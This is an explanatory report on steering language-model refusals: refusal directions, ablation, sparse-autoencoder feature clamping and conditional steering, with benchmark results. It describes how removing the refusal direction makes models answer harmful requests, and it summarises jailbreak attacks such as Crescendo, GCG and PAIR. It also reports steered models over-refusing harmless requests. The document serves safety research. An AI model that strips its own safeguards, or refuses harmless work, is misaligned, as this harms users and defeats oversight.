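# Steering a language model's refusals, and what happens when the model changes

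## What a refusal direction is and how it is used

A refusal direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal states. Shifting the model's state along it makes a refusal more or less likely, depending on which way the state is shifted. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and to answer the rest. Even after this training, models answer some requests they should decline and decline some harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Correcting the balance with more training takes time and may disturb other behaviour. Developers can instead shift the state along a refusal direction while the model runs, which researchers call steering. This is quicker and leaves the weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged.

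Developers measure a refusal direction on one checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, but they replace checkpoints often. Whether an old direction still works on a new checkpoint depends on what the method measured and how much the update changed it.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates text by predicting one token at a time. Most current chat models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long.

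A layer adds to the activation it receives and does not overwrite it. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The rest comes from a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's numbers on their own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the result as a running sum:

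h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, a(k) and m(k) are the contributions of attention and the MLP at layer k, and h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The running sum is the residual stream. Steering depends on each layer taking the whole sum as its input, so that a vector a researcher adds at layer 12 reaches layer 13 in the same way as the model's own contributions.

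Steering also needs the behaviour to correspond to a direction. An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and an activation's position along the direction gives the strength of the concept. The evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues find good support for some concepts and clear counterexamples for others. They also caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

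### Computing the direction

The usual method is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, average each set, and subtract:

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing d by its length gives r, a vector of length one that points in the same direction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (2.8, 2.9) for harmful prompts and (1, 0.5) for harmless ones. Then d is (1.8, 2.4), its length is 3, and r is (0.6, 0.8).

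*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) established the method for refusal. Computing the means took only 128 prompts of each kind, and choosing among the candidate vectors took 32 more of each kind.

The model refuses one set of prompts and answers the other, but the first set is also harmful and the second is not. Subtracting the means therefore cannot separate refusal from harmfulness. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that the two need not share a direction, and treats its own difference in means only as a harmful-versus-harmless contrast with some link to refusal.

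For four models, Arditi and colleagues compared the chat model with its base model, the version that had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. The base model's activations already lined up with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts, and much less so on harmless ones. So at least part of the direction existed before the model learned to refuse, and safety training seems to have linked refusal to a distinction the model already represented. If so, a change in safety training might break that link but leave the distinction in place.

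A difference in means exists for every layer and token position, so Arditi and colleagues had to choose one. They considered only the tokens that the chat format places between the user's instruction and the answer, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to reply. They then scored each candidate direction on the validation prompts. Adding a good direction had to make the model refuse harmless prompts, and removing it had to suppress refusal of harmful prompts while barely changing the model's predictions on harmless ones. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block particular opening words.

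The best layer and token position varied widely between models. The best layer was 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, an Alibaba model of about the same size. The best position was the last token in all three Llama 2 models and the fifth from last in both Llama 3 models, so it changed even between two generations from the same company.

To save time, Arditi and colleagues estimated refusal from the probability of the tokens that usually begin each model's refusals, as in "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A model that phrases its refusals differently would need a new list of tokens. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) removed this dependence by choosing the direction and layer from cosine similarities between activations, without using the model's output. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning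 perpendicular. Steering with this method worked about as well as with earlier ones.

### Adding and projecting out

To make refusal more likely, a developer adds a multiple of the direction to the activation h:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength. The other operation removes the part of the activation that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r (multiply matching entries, then sum) gives the position of h along r. Removing the component of h along r is called projecting out in this report and directional ablation in many papers.

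With h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8) as before, the position of h along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding 5r, which is (3, 4), gives (5, 5) and raises the position from 2 to 7. Projecting out r instead subtracts 2r, which is (1.2, 1.6), and gives (0.8, −0.6), whose position along r is zero. Adding 5r moves every activation the same distance along r, while projecting out r moves each activation by whatever distance brings its position to zero.

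The strength has no common scale across models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a strength of 100 for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, whose main finding is that different kinds of refusal have different directions. They looked for the smallest value that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones under a limit. Copying the setting from one of these models to the other would make it 40 times too high or too low. Arditi and colleagues avoided having to choose a strength by adding d itself, the full distance between the two averages, which in the example is 3r.

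### The evidence from thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the refusal direction in 13 open chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Adding the vector while the models answered 100 harmless instructions caused them to begin refusing. Gemma 7B, for example, had listed the health benefits of yoga without the vector, but with it declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Projecting the direction out while the models answered 100 harmful instructions reduced refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a typical refusal phrase dropped from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe dropped from 0.97 to 0.15. The first result shows that the direction is enough to produce refusal, and the second shows that refusal normally depends on it.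 Observing only that activations on harmful prompts lie further along the direction would not have shown either.

Refusal does not depend entirely on this direction in every model, since something else can also hold back harmful answers in Llama 2. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). With its default system prompt, which warns against harmful content, it did so 22.6% of the time. Qwen 7B stayed above 74% with or without its own system prompt, and adding Llama 2's prompt made little difference.

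Models kept most of their general ability after removing the refusal direction, losing less than 1% on average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on it, possibly because many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics models refuse to discuss.

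Arditi and colleagues say their result may not hold for larger, proprietary or later models. Their method for finding the direction relies on rules of thumb, and they call the paper "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to find one. They also do not know what the direction means, and say it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

The worry about later models has eased somewhat. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found working difference-in-means directions in Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-Mini, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2 and the older Gemma 2 2B. They also found that 28% to 48% of the attention and MLP blocks before the chosen layer accounted for 88% to 101% of the steering effect. Many blocks therefore build the direction jointly, and an update that altered some of them could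 rotate it. All four models are small or mid-sized and open, so the results provide little evidence about the largest proprietary ones.

### When zero is the wrong place to stop

Projecting out puts every activation at position zero along r. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that zero has no special meaning. In the example above, the harmless prompts average (1, 0.5), so an ordinary harmless request sits at about 1 along r, and projecting out sends the activation past that point to 0. This has little effect if the gap is small, but if typical activations lie far from zero, it puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and later layers may turn that state into nonsense.

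Their correction measures positions from the harmless average, here written m, instead of from zero:

h′ = h − (h·r)r + (m·r)r + αd

Setting α = 0 moves the activation to the average harmless prompt's position along r, and setting α = 1 moves it to the average harmful prompt's position. For h = (2, 1), the results are (1.4, 0.2) at position 1 and (3.2, 2.6) at position 4. Mathematicians call a function with a constant term like this affine, which explains the paper's title.

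Marshall and colleagues tried the method on ten open models. Plain projecting out failed most clearly in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It moved the activations much too far, and the model produced strings of digits and word fragments. The corrected formula restored coherent sentences. Plain projecting out did not move the activations much too far in Llama 2, which is a transformer, and this would explain why Arditi and colleagues saw so little damage in the transformers they tested.

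Arditi and colleagues saw related damage when they subtracted the whole vector d instead of projecting out the direction. Refusals fell just as far, but Llama 3 8B's prediction error on its own normal answers to harmless requests rose from 0.195 to 0.441, compared with 0.213 when they projected out the direction. The activations for harmless requests were already at the low end of the direction, and subtracting d pushed them well beyond it.

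The affine formula also makes the effect of α more consistent across prompts. With plain adding, a value of α at which the model answers harmless requests can still leave it refusing harmful ones. With the affine formula, Llama 3 8B behaved much more similarly on both kinds of request. The fit was imperfect, and control was best with α at −0.5 and 1.5, slightly beyond the two averages. Marshall and colleagues chose a layer near the middle of each network by reading the outputs, and found that a badly chosen layer gave either no effect or gibberish. The affine formula also requires measuring the harmless average, which can become outdated when the model changes.

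### How researchers measure refusal

Papers on steering refusals often report three rates. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses, usually reported for harmful prompts. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate alone is nearly useless for judging steering, because a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

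A response can be neither a refusal nor harmful, so the attack success rate also isn't simply 100% minus the refusal rate. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one of the steered models that Arditi and colleagues examined explained that it is round.

Measuring refusals also requires a way to decide which responses count as refusals. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes little compute but is unreliable. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) found that a keyword search scored 71.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms, while their own classifier scored 92.8 and GPT-4 scored 98.1. A detector of harmful text can't reliably identify refusals either, because when a user asks how to kill a Python process, for example, the right answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless.

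Four resources supply many of the figures:

- XSTest measures over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.
- WildGuard is a classifier, with a human-labelled test set, that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.
- CoCoNot measures whether a model declines what it should not answer for any of several reasons, including missing information and abilities it lacks. Its test set, as Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, describe it, has 1,000 queries to refuse and 379 similar ones to answer.
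- SORRY-Bench measures refusal of unsafe requests topic by topic. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, collected 440 instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and reworded each in 20 ways, among them slang, misspelling and translation.

Refusal scores from different tests are hard to compare because the tests can classify the same response differently. If a model apologizes and then does what the user asked, a keyword search counts a refusal, XSTest counts a partial refusal, and SORRY-Bench counts compliance. Scores also depend on test conditions, such as the system prompt. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B, with the same weights, fully refused 38% of the safe XSTest prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

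### What a new checkpoint can change

A developer with a refusal direction has a vector, a layer, a token position and a strength, and perhaps the average activation on harmless prompts, all measured on one checkpoint. Ordinary fine-tuning on new data can rotate the direction, and developers usually measure this drift by the cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one. New safety training can go further and change how the model stores refusal. Training a model to reason before it answers puts a long passage of its own text between the request and the reply, so the tokens where the developer measured the direction no longer come just before the answer. Replacing the model brings a different activation space, perhaps with a different number of dimensions, and the old vector can't be used there until someone works out how to map it to the new space.

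## Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature: the Phi-3 Mini experiment

A difference in means needs two sets of labelled prompts, and the direction it gives mixes refusal with harmfulness. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another way to find directions. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction in activation space. If one of the features corresponds to refusal, a developer can raise that feature without changing the others.

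O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified a sparse autoencoder feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The steered model refused unsafe requests far more often, but it also refused many more harmless ones and got worse at tasks unrelated to refusal.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

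z = TopK(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Training sets the matrices W_e and W_d and the vectors b_e and b_d so that x̂ is as close to x as possible. The list z has one value per feature and is much longer than x. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so only k features are active for each token. The decoder multiplies the value of each active feature by that feature's direction, w_i, and adds up the results. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each feature does.

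The approximation always misses something, and the missing part, x − x̂, is the error term. To steer, a developer clamps feature i, which means replacing its value z_i with a chosen number c. The decoder then produces a changed reconstruction, x̂′. O'Brien and colleagues add the error term back before passing the result to the next layer:

x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂) = x + (c − z_i) w_i

The other features cancel out, so clamping a feature while keeping the error term is the same as adding a steering vector, except that the amount added depends on how active the feature already was. In the earlier example, the activation was (2, 1) and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an SAE represents this activation by one feature with that direction and a value of 2. The reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and the error term is (0.8, −0.6). Clamping the feature at 7 changes the reconstruction to (4.2, 5.6), and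 adding the error term gives (5, 5), the same result as adding five times the direction.

### Choosing Feature 22373

O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs on every sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and steered at layer 6, where the reconstruction was by far the most accurate. Arditi and colleagues had chosen their layer by its effect on refusal. The SAE had 24,576 features, eight for every number in the activation, and k was 32. Training it took about two billion tokens and a week on one Nvidia A100. About 86% of the training examples were ordinary web text, and most of the rest were chat logs.

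To find candidate features, the researchers gave the model one harmful request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers then clamped each of these features in turn to a value of 12 and measured refusals on 250 random prompts from WildGuard's test set.

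Most of the candidate features had little effect on refusals. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 97%, and O'Brien and colleagues chose it for their main experiments. But it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 65%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 52 points to 32, so the steered model was worse than the original at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. With feature 20528, which had the second-largest effect, the model refused 84% of unsafe prompts and 18% of safe ones, widening the gap to 66 points. A developer who cared about both rates would probably have chosen 20528.

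### Results on Phi-3 Mini

The main experiments clamped Feature 22373 at 10, as a compromise, and at 12, to refuse as many unsafe prompts as possible. On the full WildGuard test set, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 58% to 91% with the clamp at 10 and to 96% at 12. Many of these prompts hide a harmful request inside a role-play or a hypothetical, so a feature found in one plain refusal also worked on very different requests. On XSTest the model already refused 90.5% of unsafe prompts, which left little room for improvement.

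O'Brien and colleagues also tested Crescendo, an attack in which another model starts with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful request over as many as ten turns. Its average success rate across five topics fell from 56% to 43% with the feature set to 10, and to 33% with the feature set to 12.

Refusals of safe WildGuard prompts rose from 6% to 41% and 68% at the two settings. Each rise was larger, in percentage points, than the rise for unsafe prompts at the same setting. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 69% to 59% and 36% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 82.5% to 70% and 36%.

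The table gives O'Brien and colleagues' results for Phi-3 Mini, including two alternatives to SAE steering and a version that steers only some prompts. A dash means they reported no figure.

| Setting | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Crescendo success | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
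| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 34.4% | – | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature 22373 at 12, only when a classifier flags the prompt | 85.9% | 9.1% | 22.0% | – | 66.2% | 84.7% |

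A system prompt that told the model to behave responsibly left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged, and it needs no access to activations. But it raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by only 11 points and more than doubled refusals of safe XSTest prompts. Attention steering makes selected heads give more weight to a marked part of the prompt, in this case the system prompt. Steering 64 of the model's 1,024 heads worked about as well on unsafe prompts as clamping at 10, but it led to more refusals of safe prompts and did not reduce Crescendo's success.

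The Crescendo figures are less dependable than the rest. The appendix gives a second set of results for the system prompt alone. The single-turn refusal rates are identical to those in the main comparison, so the set-up appears to be the same, yet average attack success is 71.2% instead of 29.4%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. That 41.8-point difference is nearly twice the 23-point improvement they report for clamping at 12.

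The researchers tested two other attacks. GCG computes a string of text that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to comply. Clamping Features 20528 and 22373 together at only 4 cut GCG's success rate from 54% to 13%. It lowered the MMLU score by three points and did not lower the GSM8K score. But the researchers had computed the strings against the unsteered model, so the test does not show how well steering would work against an attacker who accounted for it. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until it works, required much stronger steering. It still succeeded 41% of the time with Feature 22373 clamped at 10, and its success rate did not fall to 10% until the clamp reached 12.

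### Why unrelated abilities suffer

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the benchmark questions, so over-refusal does not explain its lower test scores. The model gave more wrong answers, and its scores fell in all the main MMLU subject groups, including mathematics. It also chose option C far more often than the original model did.

Imperfect reconstruction is not the cause either. When O'Brien and colleagues passed the activation through the SAE without clamping, MMLU fell by 2.3 points and GSM8K rose by 3.2. If the error term is added back, an unclamped SAE returns exactly the original activation, so it has no effect.

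To check whether refusal itself was the problem, O'Brien and colleagues also amplified Feature 216, which had been active in the same refusal. This makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy whatever the prompt. Asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model named "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing" as their creator. Amplifying Feature 216 could damage benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature. The damage therefore does not seem specific to safety, and may come from holding almost any feature at a high value on every token. This conclusion rests on a single control feature, and the researchers do not claim to know the mechanism.

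Another experiment multiplied Feature 22373's existing value instead of setting it to a constant. MMLU accuracy dropped sharply at factors above 500. Multiplying a value of zero would have had no effect, so the encoder evidently gives the feature a small value even on harmless exam questions. A developer therefore cannot rely on the feature to pick out the prompts that need steering.

### The Llama 3.1 replication

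O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, again at layer 6. Clamping Feature 28305 at 2.5 raised the refusal rate from 60% to 80% on unsafe WildGuard prompts and from 3% to 12% on safe ones. Scores fell from 68% to 59% on MMLU and from 79% to 61% on GSM8K.

The main results table appears to contain a copying error. It shows refusals of safe XSTest prompts rising from 8% to 60.65%, but 60.65% is also the GSM8K score in the same table. For the same feature at the same clamp value, the appendix gives a refusal rate of 8.00% on these prompts, the same as without steering.

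The appendix also shows a milder trade-off at lower clamp values. At a clamp value of 1.5, the model refused 73% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 7% of safe ones, while MMLU fell by 2.4 points and GSM8K rose slightly. But the useful range is narrow. GSM8K accuracy fell from 77% at 2 to 61% at 2.5 and 7% at 3. Clamp values, like steering strengths, do not carry over between models. The compromise setting in Phi-3 Mini was 10.

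### Steering only when a classifier asks for it

Because steering does most of its harm on prompts that don't need it, O'Brien and colleagues tried a version that first runs the WildGuard classifier on the prompt. If the classifier labels the prompt unsafe, the system holds Feature 22373 at 12. Otherwise the model runs without the SAE.

This kept most of the benefit and removed most of the side effects. The model refused 86% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9% of safe ones, and MMLU stayed within three points of the original. It refused fewer unsafe prompts than constant steering did because the classifier missed some of them. An attack that evades the classifier would also prevent the steering. The WildGuard figures may somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the same classifier was used to decide when to steer and to label which answers were refusals, and its developers also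 built the test set. Conditional activation steering, the subject of the next section, uses the model's own activations to decide when to steer.

### What later work changed

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) later searched for refusal features more systematically in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They started from the difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer they took the ten features whose directions were closest to it, and from these they kept the 20 that contributed most to the model's choice between starting a refusal and starting an answer. Lowering these features together reduced refusals. O'Brien and colleagues had already found two features in Phi-3 Mini that could each produce refusals. In this later study, refusal involved more features, spread over several layers.

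Yeo and colleagues also separated features that respond to particular harms from those more closely tied to refusing. When they suppressed the harm features, activity in the refusal features fell by about half in both Gemma and Llama. Suppressing a much larger set of random features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Recognizing harm thus seems to contribute to refusal, as Arditi and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models had suggested. Refusal features were also weaker on disguised requests that got past the model's training than on plain versions of the same requests, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. That fits the GCG result on Phi-3 Mini, since clamping keeps a feature active that the attack would otherwise weaken.

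The same basic trade-off appears in a newer family of models, Alibaba's Qwen3. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the Qwen3 chat models and searched for a refusal feature much as O'Brien and colleagues had. In the 4-billion-parameter model, adding the feature's direction raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 69% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe ones from 3% to 52%. On WildGuard, refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 14 percentage points and refusals of safe ones by 26. Beyond a certain steering strength, refusals of unsafe prompts fell almost to zero, apparently because the model broke down. He and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and their steering results cover only refusal, so the effect on other abilities is unknown.

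In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that raising refusal features is not enough while the features that support a harmful answer stay active. Their method first lets the unsteered model begin an answer and finds the features that support that beginning. It then regenerates the answer with those features set to zero, and boosts a fixed set of refusal features for the first few tokens. They tested it on 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as planning a film's crowdfunding campaign.

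Qwen3.5-4B-Base gave harmful responses to 90% of these requests. An adapted version of O'Brien and colleagues' method reduced this to 65%, and 19% of the model's outputs were degenerate text. REINS reduced harmful responses to 26% and raised clear refusals from 4% to 64%. Applying REINS to every prompt lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4%. A gate that applied it only to risky-looking prompts restored the score to 49.9% with almost no loss of safety.

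The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Ding and colleagues worked mainly with base models, which have had little or no training to refuse, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified Phi-3 Mini's existing tendency to refuse. Ding and colleagues had also revised the test requests until most of them worked on this same Qwen model. REINS also takes extra computation, because it has to start each steered answer twice.

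Choosing a better feature in advance might avoid some of the damage. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was and how far it spread to other features. Statistics computed before any steering, such as how crowded the dictionary is around a feature's direction, partly predicted both. But the most useful statistics differed between models, so a screening rule fitted on one model may not work on another. Duan steered ordinary features on Wikipedia text, one token at a time, and has not shown that the method would have picked feature 20528 over 22373. An SAE can also split one concept across several similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, improved steering on tasks such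 as detoxification by including a chosen feature's near neighbours.

### Whether refusal features survive a new checkpoint

To use Feature 22373, a developer needs the SAE for layer 6, the feature's number and a clamp value. All three come from one checkpoint of Phi-3 Mini, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test them on a fine-tuned version.

The nearest evidence comes from *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models and swapped them. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations nearly as well as the chat model's own SAE, judged by how well the model still predicted text. The exceptions were a few unusually large activations, under 1% of the total and mostly at the token that opens a text or at line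 breaks. The swap failed in the first version of Gemma 2B, where the chat model's weights differed unusually widely from the base model's. This suggests that how much training changes the weights matters more than whether it is safety training.

Repairing an SAE can take much less data than training a new one. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, and the SAE then reconstructed those activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

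These tests measure reconstruction over ordinary text, and refusal is a small part of what an activation contains, so an SAE could reconstruct a new checkpoint's activations well even if its refusal feature had stopped working. Kissane and colleagues left the comparison of individual features for later work, along with the question of why chat models refuse and base models do not when their activations are so similar.

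Yeo and colleagues come closer to testing refusal features. Their SAEs were trained on base models, but the selected features controlled refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the SAEs were still useful after safety training. However, the researchers chose the features on the chat models, so the result does not show that a feature chosen on one checkpoint still works on the next. Some of the selected features also had no clear connection to refusal, and Yeo and colleagues expect SAEs trained on chat models to do better.

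How well SAE features steer refusals also depends on the text used to train the SAE. In a second post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild the refusal direction of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat from SAE features. They could not rebuild it from a few interpretable features of an SAE trained on web text, and that SAE's most refusal-related feature steered less well than the direction itself. An SAE trained for the same model on chat data had better features for steering. Chat data may not be essential in larger models, since He and colleagues found a working refusal feature in Qwen3 with SAEs trained only on educational web text.

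A developer who trains a new SAE for each checkpoint has to search for the feature again, even if the model has barely changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs trained on the same model and data, but from different random starting weights, can learn largely different features. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their features in common. Top-k SAEs, the kind used on Phi-3 Mini, were more sensitive to the starting weights than an older type. Fine-tuning the old SAE might keep the features in place, but Kissane and colleagues did not check whether features kept their meanings when they fine-tuned SAEs.

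If the old SAE is kept unchanged, poor reconstruction does not by itself corrupt the new checkpoint's activations, because the error term is added back. Steering changes the activation only by (c − z_i) w_i. The old encoder may compute z_i inaccurately on the new checkpoint, which would make the steering too strong or too weak. The larger risk is that adding w_i no longer causes refusals through the later layers, and a difference-in-means direction carries the same risk.

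Two newer tools could help move features between models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) refines the crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of features for a base model and its chat version, so researchers can see which concepts shift or appear during chat training. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) maps an SAE's weights from one model to another of a different size, which saves some of the compute needed to train a new SAE. For an updated checkpoint of the same model, a simpler, direct test would be to clamp the old feature at the old value and measure refusals of safe and unsafe prompts again.

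## Refusing by type of request: conditional activation steering

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a model refuse almost everything. Hermes 2 Pro, which Nous Research built from Llama 3 8B, refused 1% of harmless requests without the vector and 92% with it. O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of this damage in Phi-3 Mini by running a separate classifier first and steering only the prompts it flagged. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST, which uses the model's own activations as the classifier and adds the refusal vector only when an activation early in the network indicates a chosen type of request.

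The check adds very little computation because the model computes the activation anyway. A developer can also make the model refuse requests that aren't harmful, such as legal questions, or refuse everything except health questions.

### The rule

CAST needs two vectors. The refusal vector v changes what the model does, and the condition vector c detects the type of request. For an activation h, the rule is:

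h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, sim is cosine similarity, and α is the steering strength. The function f equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, or the reverse if the developer chooses to steer below the threshold.

Comparing an activation with its own projection looks roundabout, but it reduces to something simpler. The projection is (h·c / c·c) c, and substituting this into the formula for cosine similarity gives:

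sim(h, proj_c h) = (h·c)² / (|h| |c| |h·c|) = |h·c| / (|h| |c|)

This is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The length of the activation therefore doesn't affect the score, and an activation pointing directly away from c scores as high as one pointing in the same direction as c.

Suppose c is (1, 0) and θ is 0.7. The activation (4, 3) has length 5 and projection (4, 0), so its similarity is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8, and CAST steers. The activation (3, 4) has the same length but projection (3, 0), so its similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6, and CAST does not steer.

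In practice, Lee and colleagues apply tanh to each number in the projection before the comparison, because they found this made the behaviour more predictable. Tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1, so the score only approximates the absolute cosine.

CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, CAST adds refusal vectors at several layers for every token of the answer. In Hermes 2 Pro, it checks for harmful requests at layer 7 and adds the refusal vectors, one per layer, at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. Since the check covers only the prompt, CAST does not react if an answer turns harmful partway through.

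### Finding the vectors and the threshold

For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chat models. To each instruction they attached 100 pairs of typical openings, one from a refusal and one from a compliant answer, which made 10,000 contrasting pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so the contrast does not mix refusal with harmfulness, as comparing harmful and harmless prompts does.

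The condition vector for harmful requests comes from comparing activations on harmful prompts with activations on Alpaca instructions. A language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts in the 45 categories of an early version of SORRY-Bench, and the researchers paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, whereas for the refusal vector they averaged only over the opening of the answer.

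At each layer they subtracted the overall average and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the examples vary most. Unlike a difference in means, this calculation ignores the labels, so it finds the right direction only if the contrast between the two sets is the largest difference among the examples.

A grid search determines when to apply the refusal vector. It records the similarity of every training prompt at each layer in the first half of the network, then tries combinations of layer, threshold and whether the similarity must be above or below that threshold. It keeps the combination with the best F1 score. The researchers chose the refusal vector's strength and layers by hand. Most of their experiments took under an hour to reproduce, and using more training prompts soon stopped helping.

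The chosen settings differ widely between models. For Zephyr Beta, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, steering turns on when the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558, while for the smaller of two Qwen 1.5 models it turns on when the similarity at layer 8 is above 0.031. For Hermes 2 Pro, steering turns on when the similarity is *below* 0.048, so harmful prompts are less aligned with the "harmful" vector than harmless ones. This can happen because the researchers subtract the average activation before computing the vector but not before checking a prompt, which can leave harmful prompts closer to zero along the vector.

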